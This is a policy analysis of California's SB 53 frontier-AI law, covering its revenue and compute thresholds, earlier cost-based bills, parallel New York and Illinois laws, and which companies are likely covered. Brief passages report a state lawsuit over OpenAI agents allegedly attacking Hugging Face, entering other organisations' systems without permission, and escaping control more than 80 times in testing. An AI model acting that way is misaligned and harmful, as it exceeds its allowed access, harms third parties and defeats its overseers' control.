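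These uncertainties give companies some room to plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that developers will structure their operations to stay under the revenue threshold. Splitting a company in two won't work while both halves have the same owner, because of the affiliate rule. Selling through an independent reseller might work. If customers pay the reseller $800 million and the reseller pays the laboratory $450 million, the laboratory stays in the lower tier.

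But giving up $350 million of sales would cost a developer more than writing a framework. *More on SB 53* compares the threshold to a French rule that applies once a firm has fifty employees and distorts the growth of firms near that size. The comparison fits a developer with steady sales just below $500 million, which could delay a large invoice until January. A startup that doubles its revenue every year would gain little time by doing this.

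### The laboratory with plenty of money and little revenue

The main objection to the test is that revenue measures what a company sells, which can be very different from what it is able to build. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion, trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and has revenue of $20 million. The model used five times the act's compute threshold for a frontier model, and as *More on SB 53* puts it, a model of this size "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Yet the laboratory's revenue puts it in the lower tier, so it does not have to produce a framework or summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and it is not subject to the act's civil penalty.

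The gap in coverage is largest for a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own researchers. It may have little revenue because it sells nothing, and it does not have to provide a transparency report or any summary of the risks of internal use.

Before the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar objection. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they argued that the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They quoted the 2025 California report, which cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer because small companies can build influential and risky models. Both the report and the letter gave DeepSeek as an example. But removing the revenue test would probably not bring DeepSeek under the law, because even its later V4 Pro model appears to fall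 well below the compute threshold.

The letter also describes the bill as covering models above the threshold "only if" their developers have at least $500 million in revenue. This omits the lower tier. Lawfare notes that a laboratory with no revenue must still publish basic information when it releases a frontier model. The act's rules on incidents, false statements and whistleblowers also apply to such a laboratory. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists an internal reporting channel among the duties of all frontier developers, but the statute requires one only of large frontier developers.

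The Attorney General may have another way to seek penalties. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) identifies the law as the Unfair Competition Law, which also prohibits illegal practices, and reports that the suit seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

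California's Unfair Competition Law has no revenue threshold, so the Attorney General could argue that a frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less engages in an illegal business practice when it breaks SB 53. The developer would reply that the legislature chose to fine only developers with more revenue than that. Even if the state won, it would take 400 violations at $2,500 each to match SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation.

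The argument for the revenue threshold is that safety programmes are expensive and companies with large legal departments can absorb the cost more easily than smaller competitors. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recommended a revenue threshold, then $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic supported the bill partly because it spared smaller companies, which Anthropic called "less likely to develop powerful models". That is a reason not to regulate small companies in general, but it doesn't apply to one that has already trained a frontier model.

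The cost argument has more force, especially as computing gets cheaper and companies with modest budgets reach 10^26 operations. It is much weaker for a laboratory with $3 billion, which could pay for a framework with a tiny part of its training budget. The act's instructions to the Department of Technology for reviewing the definition describe the intended targets as "well-resourced frontier developers". The current test leaves out this laboratory, even though it is well-resourced by any ordinary standard.

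In November 2026 a panel of four experts gave Newsom recommendations for new AI legislation. The recommendations reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) don't include a change to the $500 million revenue threshold. Two of them would strengthen rules that already apply to developers with little revenue. One would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and the other would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

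## Why the law uses revenue instead of training cost

California's legislators tried a test based on training cost before they chose revenue. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a cost test, and so did the first version of New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 left it out in 2025, and New York removed its own early the next year.

### SB 1047's cost test

SB 1047 regulated "covered models". In the version of June 2024, a model could become one in either of two ways:

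```
new model          trained with > 10^26 operations
                   and compute cost > $100 million

fine-tuned model   made from a covered model
                   with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations
```

The cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This price applied equally to developers that owned their chips and those that rented them. Legislators later changed the second route to require that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million.

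In its June 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the $100 million training-cost threshold to reassure startups. A new state body could have changed the compute thresholds starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

The committee was less happy with the fine-tuning threshold. A model's original developer would have remained responsible for fine-tuned versions until someone else used 3 × 10^25 operations on the model. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples. Those examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. A customer could therefore have changed a model's behaviour long before becoming responsible for it. SB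 53 avoids this mismatch by having no separate fine-tuning threshold.

### Problems with measuring cost

The price of computing falls, so a fixed sum buys more operations each year. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, combined with a price improvement of 1.3 times a year, gives:

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
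| 2024 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $41 million | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $25 million | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $15 million | 6.9 × 10^26 |

At these prices, SB 1047's effective compute threshold would already have been 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, and by 2030 it would have been almost seven times the bill's stated 10^26. Heim and Koessler assumed favourable rental prices, and the market average was probably higher. But even at twice their price, the cost condition would have begun to exclude some models above 10^26 operations after little more than a year.

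A cost test automatically follows the leading developers because it drops models that have become cheap to train, even if they are still dangerous. Whether this is a defect depends on the law's purpose. In 2024, the committee noted that the legislature might have to step in if models at 10^26 operations proved harmful and cost less than $100 million.

A second weakness of the training-cost test is that it relies on the developer's own estimate. Cloud companies charge different prices for different chips, and less for long contracts than for short ones, so developers can arrive at different figures for the "average market price". The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s described earlier used about 70 million chip-hours, and a developer might reasonably assess the price at either $1.50 or $1.40 an hour. At $1.50 the run costs $105 million and SB 1047 covers the model, but at $1.40 it costs $98 million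 and the developer has no duties under the bill.

Outsiders would have had trouble challenging the result of a training-cost test, because they would have needed both the developer's chip records and a defensible price for the compute. Challenging a result under a compute threshold also requires the chip records, but not the price. If an outsider's estimate of the operations is 1.4 times the true number and the assumed price is 1.5 times the true price, the errors multiply, and the estimated cost is 2.1 times the true cost.

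SB 1047 also tied its penalties to cost. The state could have fined a developer up to 10 per cent of what it spent on developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. The state might therefore have had to argue about cost twice, once to show that the bill applied and again to set the fine.

### Newsom's objection to size and cost

In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, Newsom objected to regulating "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

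Changing from cost to revenue answers neither objection, because SB 53 still excludes small, specialised models and covers large ones regardless of how people use them. It mainly avoids the second objection by requiring much less of developers than SB 1047, which would have made them build in a shutdown capability, hire auditors and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

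### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

Newsom asked for a policy based on evidence, and the working group he appointed spent a chapter of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on how to decide which developers a law should cover. It sorted thresholds into four kinds:

| Kind | Possible use in AI | Example from another field | The working group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping US workplace-injury records | Generic versions generally undesirable |
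| Cost | Training compute, or the money spent on it | Permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of air pollutants | Should not be used alone |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, with practical problems |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, with practical problems |

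This scheme classes both the operations and the dollars spent on training as measures of cost, and revenue as a property of the developer. SB 53 therefore combines a cost threshold, measured in operations, with a developer threshold, measured in revenue.

The working group mainly advised legislatures to start from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to encourage startups can exempt firms with few employees or little revenue, while one worried about misuse would do better to test what models can do. The group also suggested three practical checks: how early a developer can know that it is covered, whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, it warned that an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which can lead to low compliance. SB 53 also leaves that decision to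 the company.

The group warned that developer thresholds can miss small companies with influential models and catch huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look fairly small by conventional measures such as head count. The group cautioned against customary business measures "that do not consider the specifics of the AI industry". Total revenue is one such measure, because it combines a company's AI revenue with revenue from everything else it sells.

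The group also had doubts about monetary cost, which it considered difficult to calibrate across developers. It thought training compute might still be the most attractive cost-based measure if governments used it only as an easy first filter to find developers that deserved a closer look. The group wanted governments to be able to replace whatever measure they chose, not only update the number. People who commented on the group's draft agreed that thresholds would have to change over time, but they disagreed about compute, with some calling it necessary and others wanting the group to dismiss it more firmly.

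### The argument for regulating companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan took a more favourable view of developer thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that the law should regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than individual models. Training methods change quickly, so a definition based on a model's technical features may soon become outdated. Many of the dangers also depend on how a company behaves across all its work, such as how it protects its weights or what it lets unreleased models do internally.

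This argument fits SB 53's upper tier fairly well, since a framework describes a company's general practices and covers internal use. It supports the use of revenue less clearly, because Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested looking at a company's total spending on AI research and development. That spending shows how much a company is trying to build, while revenue only measures what it sells. SB 53 also remains partly a law about models, because a developer must meet the compute threshold before its revenue matters.

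### SB 53 goes from compute alone to $500 million

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a narrower bill, largely about whistleblowers. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the working group had reported. The definition of a covered developer then changed twice in two months:

| Version | Compute | Annual gross revenue | Developers that pass only the compute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 8 July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | No condition | All duties |
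| Committee amendments, hearing of 16 July | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million | No duties |
| Amendments of 5 September, later enacted | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million, affiliates included | Lighter duties |

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted at the time that the first of these versions had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and the New York bill. SB 53 therefore relied on compute alone for a few days, and the cost test was already gone when the revenue test was added.

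The September amendments narrowed the bill for most purposes. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue, for example, went from the full duties to the lighter ones. But a developer with $50 million, which the July amendments had exempted completely, was covered again. The September text also included affiliates' revenue. Under the July amendments, only the revenue of "the person" that trained the model counted, so a retailer might have avoided the bill by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

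### The reasons on the record

The committee explained the first revenue condition in its July analysis. It quoted the working group's doubts about relying on compute and wrote that Wiener had agreed to a second threshold "in response to these concerns". The condition would limit the bill to major developers and spare smaller startups. The $100 million figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published on 7 July. SB 1047 had also used $100 million, but for the cost of a single training run.

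The working group's doubts about compute are a reason to add another measure, but the same chapter warns against developer thresholds, and the committee does not address that warning. Revenue also does not provide the closer look that the working group wanted after a first filter, because it does not measure what a model can do. Protecting startups is the stronger of the committee's two reasons, and the working group had accepted revenue as a suitable measure for that purpose.

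There is much less explanation for the increase to $500 million. In its September analysis, the committee lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't say who asked for the higher figure or why it should be five times the old one.

The committee's analyses don't establish whether industry lobbying led to the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The timing is consistent with lobbying, and companies with revenue between those amounts had an obvious interest in the change. But the joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued against judging developers by size at all, so it isn't evidence that those groups wanted a higher threshold. They may have asked for one in private, or Wiener may have offered it to win votes.

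A finding deleted from the bill gives a better clue to the purpose of the revenue test. Senator Scott Wiener's July draft stated that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, similarly promised that the bill would apply to a small number of well-resourced companies. At that point, the draft used compute to identify both advanced models and rich developers. The relettered findings in the committee's July amendments indicate that it removed this finding when it added the revenue condition. The deletion makes sense because Heim and Koessler's estimate was already well below "hundreds of millions", and falling prices were bound to make the finding less accurate.

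### The findings on smaller companies

Two findings that stayed in the bill also concern smaller companies. One is the call, mentioned earlier, to "track the frontier" while sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier". In the other, the Legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may become dangerous in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The call to spare companies behind the frontier is a weak justification for the revenue test. It describes companies that are both smaller and behind the frontier, and the compute threshold already excludes most of those. The revenue test mainly helps small companies that have trained a frontier model, which are not behind the frontier in the act's own terms. The finding about future risks is a better justification, because in it the legislature treats small companies as a separate group and leaves their risks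 for later. But that finding concerns future danger, and a small company that has already passed 10^26 operations might be dangerous today.

### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used training cost to define both frontier models and large developers. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A "large developer" was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

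The second condition had little effect on who was covered, because anyone who trained a model that met the first definition had already spent more than $100 million on it. The total could matter only for models that qualified in another way, such as by being distilled from a frontier model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with the cost thresholds still in it, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace them. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned that the statute as enacted was not the one companies would have to follow. The New York State Senate's amending bill repealed the original article and substituted a new one. The bill also repeats California's statement that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

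Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's new revenue threshold as identical to SB 53's, at more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The firm thinks the change narrows the group of large frontier developers and may make it easier to comply in several states. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law covers a model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state, while SB 53 has no such express limit.

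Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two thresholds: 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, for a large frontier developer. New York's amended act and the Illinois law both apply from January 2027. From then on, a developer that knows its tier in California will usually know its tier in the other two states.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that a bipartisan draft in the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses the $500 million figure to define large frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft sets a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. A laboratory with no sales would therefore not count as a frontier developer at all, much as under SB 53's July amendments.

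### What the change gained and lost

Revenue does better than cost on the working group's three practical checks, though not perfectly on any of them:

| Check | Cost of training compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer know early? | Yes, but only as an estimate | Usually, since the figure is for the previous year |
| Is there an agreed way to measure it? | No standard average price for cloud computing | Accounting rules, with some open questions |
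| Can outsiders verify it? | Rarely, without private records of chips and prices | Often for listed companies, rarely for private ones |

As computing gets cheaper, a training-cost test covers fewer of the models trained with a given amount of compute. A fixed revenue threshold covers more companies as prices rise and the AI market grows. Covering too many companies is easier to accept in a safety law, because it leads to extra disclosure, while covering too few could let a developer disclose nothing about a dangerous model.

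What SB 53 lost is a connection between a developer's duties and the size of what it is building. Four invented developers show this, with compute priced at $70 million for 10^26 operations:

| Developer | Training compute | Compute cost | Revenue | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $350 million | $10 billion | Covered | Upper tier |
| Laboratory living on investment | 5 × 10^26 | $350 million | $20 million | Covered | Lower tier |
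| Bank | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | $30 billion | Not covered | Upper tier |
| Startup | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | $5 million | Not covered | Lower tier |

The second and third rows are hard to defend because the laboratory has lighter duties than the bank, even though it used about four times as much compute. The working group predicted that developer thresholds would produce these two errors.

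But by 2030 the same training run would cost about $73 million, and SB 1047 would no longer have covered the laboratory's model. SB 53 would still require a transparency report and incident reports. It also covers the startup, which SB 1047 would not have covered even at the start. Much of the gain therefore comes from giving developers below the revenue threshold some duties instead of none. The legislature could also have done this with a cost test, by using cost only to decide which developers fall in the upper tier.

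California could also have put a developer in the upper tier if either its revenue or its AI spending was high, which would have included the laboratory. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, shows how a statute might define such spending. Its "AI-related development expenditures" include money for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. This definition covers more than the cost of one training run and doesn't depend on an average cloud price. The spending would still be hard to verify at a private company, and if a legislature used it as a threshold, money spent on safety testing would count towards putting a developer under the heavier duties.

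## Which companies fall in each tier

SB 53 does not create an official list of covered companies, and no state agency has the job of naming them. In July 2026, an article in the National Law Review was still advising companies to do their own "threshold analysis".

On the public evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the upper tier. Google very probably is too, Meta probably is, and Microsoft and Amazon could be. No company is clearly in the lower tier. Nvidia looks more likely to be outside the act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Mistral also appear to be outside it, because the figures they have published for their models imply far fewer than 10^26 operations.

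### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A company's own statement that SB 53 covers it is the best evidence available, because the company has the training records and financial accounts and has little reason to claim duties it doesn't have. But such statements usually leave out which models are above the threshold, so they may not show which models need a transparency report.

A framework written for SB 53 is nearly as good, and it also indicates the tier, since only large frontier developers have to publish one. A general safety policy is much weaker evidence, because a company can write one without having passed 10^26 operations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but also Cohere, a Canadian company, and Magic, a startup. Companies began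 publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, long before SB 53 existed.

Outside estimates of training compute are useful when a developer has published a model's number of active parameters and training tokens. They are particularly good for ruling models out, because an estimate of 3 × 10^24 operations would have to be too low by a factor of more than 30 for the model to reach the compute threshold. For closed models, the estimates depend on guesses about both numbers.

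Hardware comes last, because it shows what a company could train and not what it has trained. In August 2025 Microsoft said that it had trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size takes a long time to reach the threshold:

```
15,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4    ≈ 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second
10^26 ÷ (5.9 × 10^18)          ≈ 195 days
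```

A run of more than six months seems unlikely, so MAI-1-preview was probably below the threshold. If Microsoft used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, however, the time needed to reach it falls to about 97 days, which is long but not absurd. Chip ownership can be an even more misleading guide to who is covered. Amazon built a very large cluster, Project Rainier, for Anthropic to use, but SB 53 attributes the computing power to the developer that trains the model.

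### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have tied their frameworks to SB 53

OpenAI is the clearest case of a large frontier developer. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is identified in the text as the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53 and names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the subsidiary responsible for complying with the act. OpenAI also commits to a review at least every 12 months and to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The act imposes those duties only on large frontier developers. The framework does not call OpenAI a "large frontier developer", but it strongly implies that the company considers itself one.

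OpenAI (2026) published this framework on 28 May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made those commitments binding.

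OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that its Preparedness Framework, an older safety policy, required extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. If OpenAI had thought the act didn't cover it, it could have ended the dispute by saying so. Its reply doesn't quite admit that it is covered, since a company with no duties under the act also complies with it, but the later framework means this no longer matters. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating, so the dispute produced no official view of OpenAI's status.

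Anthropic is almost as clear a case. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic said it had endorsed SB 53 because "frontier AI developers like ourselves" should be transparent about catastrophic risks. It also said that its new Frontier Compliance Framework would be its framework for complying with the act, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic describes the framework requirement as applying to "frontier AI developers", which is too broad, but it plainly considers itself covered by the requirement.

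There is less outside evidence about Anthropic's compute. Early in 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that future models would be much bigger. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins named only OpenAI and xAI as having recent models above the threshold, but expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. If those accounts are right, Anthropic crossed the threshold in late 2025 or later, or had at least started a training run that would cross it. Anthropic's own statement is stronger evidence than either account.

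xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before the act took effect. The company says the document complies with SB 53 and quotes the main part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI also says that its employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, which resembles the reporting channel that the act requires of large frontier developers. A company could in principle write a compliant framework without having to. But Epoch AI had already identified xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26, and xAI had the hardware for it. Its Colossus cluster started in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, enough to reach the threshold in about a month.

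### Revenue is not in doubt for any of the eight

Coverage in 2026 depends on revenue from calendar year 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about $400 billion, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia also had hundreds of times the revenue threshold. Microsoft's and Nvidia's fiscal years don't match the calendar year, but both companies are so far above the threshold that adjusting for this makes no difference.

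OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2025 and did not have to publish accounts, but their reported annual revenue run rates are enough to place both above the $500 million threshold. Anthropic said its run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. If its monthly sales never fell below January's level of about $83 million, it booked at least $1 billion in the year, twice the threshold. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its run rate had reached $10 billion. At that pace, it would bring in $5 billion in the second half of the year alone.

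xAI is the one company of the eight whose tier could depend on affiliates, because its own AI sales in 2025 were small compared with OpenAI's. Elon Musk merged xAI with X, his social network, in March 2025, and X alone has annual revenue well above $500 million. Musk controlled both companies before the merger, so X was an affiliate for the whole year. He also controls SpaceX, a rocket company with revenue in the billions. Tesla would be harder to classify, since Musk runs it but owns well under half of the shares, but xAI is over the threshold without it.

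| Company | Evidence on compute | Revenue in 2025, with affiliates | The company's own documents | Likely tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside analysts put recent models above 10^26 in October 2025 | At least $5 billion, inferred from run rate | Framework written for SB 53, May 2026 | Upper | Very high |
| Anthropic | Its own statement; no published total | At least $1 billion, inferred from run rate | Framework written for SB 53, December 2025 | Upper | Very high |
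| xAI | Grok-3 estimated above 10^26; hardware to match | More than $1 billion, counting X | Framework declared compliant with SB 53, December 2025 | Upper | Very high |
| Google | No published total; a 2023 model estimated at half the threshold | About $400 billion | General safety policy by December 2025 | Upper | High |
| Meta | Largest model with published figures at about half the threshold | About $200 billion | General safety policy by December 2025 | Upper | Moderate |
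| Amazon | No parameter or token counts for its Nova models | About $700 billion | General safety policy by December 2025 | Upper, if covered | Low |
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview probably below the threshold | About $300 billion | General safety policy by December 2025 | Upper, if covered | Low |
| Nvidia | Largest model with published figures at about a fifth of the threshold | About $200 billion | General safety policy by December 2025 | Probably not covered | Low |

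These five companies all have too much revenue to be in the lower tier, so each is either a large frontier developer or not a frontier developer at all.

### Google and Meta

Google does not publish parameter or token counts for its leading Gemini models, but Epoch AI estimated that training Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations. A run twice that size would reach the law's threshold of 10^26, and compute for the biggest models was growing about fivefold a year. Google could have spent the extra compute on many models instead of one, or relied on better algorithms, but it would be surprising if it had never started a run that large.

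Meta is less certain, and the reason is partly that it has published more. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations. In April 2025 Meta described a larger model called Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, and said that the training data for its Llama 4 models came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion:

```
6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25
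```

This is about half the threshold. Meta announced Behemoth while still training it, and used it as a teacher for a smaller Llama 4 model. On the likely reading of SB 53, Behemoth's compute would not count towards the smaller model, which was far below 10^26 operations on its own.

The case for putting Meta in the upper tier therefore depends on what it has trained since. Meta has the money and chips for a training run well above 10^26 operations, so it is probably covered, but this is an inference about the company's ambitions rather than a measurement of the compute it has used.

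### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, but each investor's status as a frontier developer depends on the models it trains itself. SB 53 has no rule for adding affiliates' compute together, and selling access to another company's model doesn't count as training it.

Amazon and Microsoft both train their own models. Amazon has released its Nova models without parameter or token counts, so there is almost no basis for estimating their training compute. Microsoft's MAI-1-preview was far enough below the threshold that only a later, larger run would bring the company under the law. Either company could easily pay for such a run. The table lists their tier as "upper, if covered" because the evidence doesn't establish that either is covered.

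The models Nvidia has published figures for are fairly small. Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, has 340 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia has since moved towards sparse models, which need less compute for each token. It also builds on other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama, but a model based on Llama 3.1 405B would start at about 4 × 10^25 operations even if all the earlier compute counted. Nothing in these figures suggests that SB 53 covers Nvidia, but confidence is low because the company could have a large run under way.

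### The Attorney General's suit does not settle OpenAI's status

The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, would be the most obvious place for an official statement about coverage. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. In the opening pages, the state calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and does not describe it as a frontier developer or a large frontier developer.

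IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the same two claims. The first is that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a danger to the public. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Engadget mentions SB 53 in its report of the suit.

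The state could still allege a violation of SB 53 through the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it rely on violations of other statutes. It would have to prove that OpenAI had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's framework would be strong evidence, and the state could also demand the training records. But the California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so the state might have to fight for those records.

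The state does not need any of this to win on the claims it has brought, because a company can mislead customers or create a nuisance with a model of any size. SB 53 would also fit many of the alleged facts poorly. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state's choice of laws therefore does not suggest that it thinks OpenAI is outside SB 53.

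The state is suing OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants whom it can identify later. OpenAI's framework gives responsibility for SB 53 to OpenAI OpCo LLC, which the suit does not name. The group's revenue would put any of these companies in the upper tier if that company were a frontier developer, but the act's duties fall on the "person" that trained the model. If the state later added an SB 53 claim, it would have to show that one of its defendants was that person or add OpenAI OpCo to the case.

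### Little is known about closed models released in 2026

OpenAI's framework covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them, but the company does not name any of those models or give a compute figure. The framework also covers models that the EU regulates most heavily, for which the threshold is 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore fall under the framework without reaching California's threshold of 10^26, so inclusion is not evidence that a model passed 10^26. System cards are not evidence of this either, because companies were already publishing them voluntarily before the act.

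Outsiders sometimes can't estimate a model's compute because they don't know which model it is. According to Engadget, OpenAI has said that the models behind the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 and an unnamed "even more capable pre-release model".

For a closed model, modest changes in the assumptions are enough to change the answer. Suppose a company trains one with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, and outsiders somehow learn both numbers but not the amount of later training:

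```
original run                                   7.2 × 10^25
with later training equal to a quarter of it   9.0 × 10^25
with later training equal to half of it        1.08 × 10^26
```

The model is a frontier model only in the last case. In practice, outsiders don't know the first two numbers either, and 200 billion or 500 billion active parameters might be as reasonable a guess as 300 billion. With 500 billion, the original training run alone would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

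This uncertainty doesn't affect the placements of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because all three have tied their frameworks to the act. Google's and Meta's placements are less certain, although their resources make coverage likely. The placements of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia depend almost entirely on how the uncertainty is resolved. For all eight companies, it also affects which models need a transparency report, because a company's newest model isn't always the one that took the most compute to train.

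The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 want developers to disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. That disclosure would not fill this gap, because it would measure how much research AI systems are doing. A developer could report it in full without revealing how many operations went into any particular model.

### Nobody can be shown to be in the lower tier

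The obvious candidates for the lower tier are laboratories funded by investment. The Los Angeles Times cites an August 2026 report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That leaves about $183 billion for all other companies. One per cent of that would pay for more than 40 training runs of 10^26 operations, at an estimated $41 million each in 2026.

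Safe Superintelligence is the company whose finances best fit the lower tier. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. It planned to build a safe superintelligent system before selling anything, so it had no product revenue. If it has started a training run above 10^26 operations, it belongs in the lower tier. But it would not have to publish anything until it released a model, so the public could remain unaware of the run for years.

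Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's computers, which is very different from training a model with 10^26 operations. Because customers choose the data and direct the training, Thinking Machines looks more like a cloud provider than a developer when it runs Tinker. It may also be training a large model of its own, but Tinker is not evidence of that.

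Reflection AI also raised $2 billion in 2025 and announced that it would build open-weight frontier models. The announcement alone would not bring it under the act. Reflection's chief executive said in October 2025 that its first large model would train on tens of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 556 billion active parameters to reach the threshold. A sparse model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4 Pro, would take about 8.8 × 10^24 operations to train on the same number of tokens, too few for the act to apply.

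Cohere has customers and a published safety policy but far less revenue than OpenAI. Its Command A model has 111 billion parameters, all active, and would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. To be covered, Cohere would need to have trained a much larger model.

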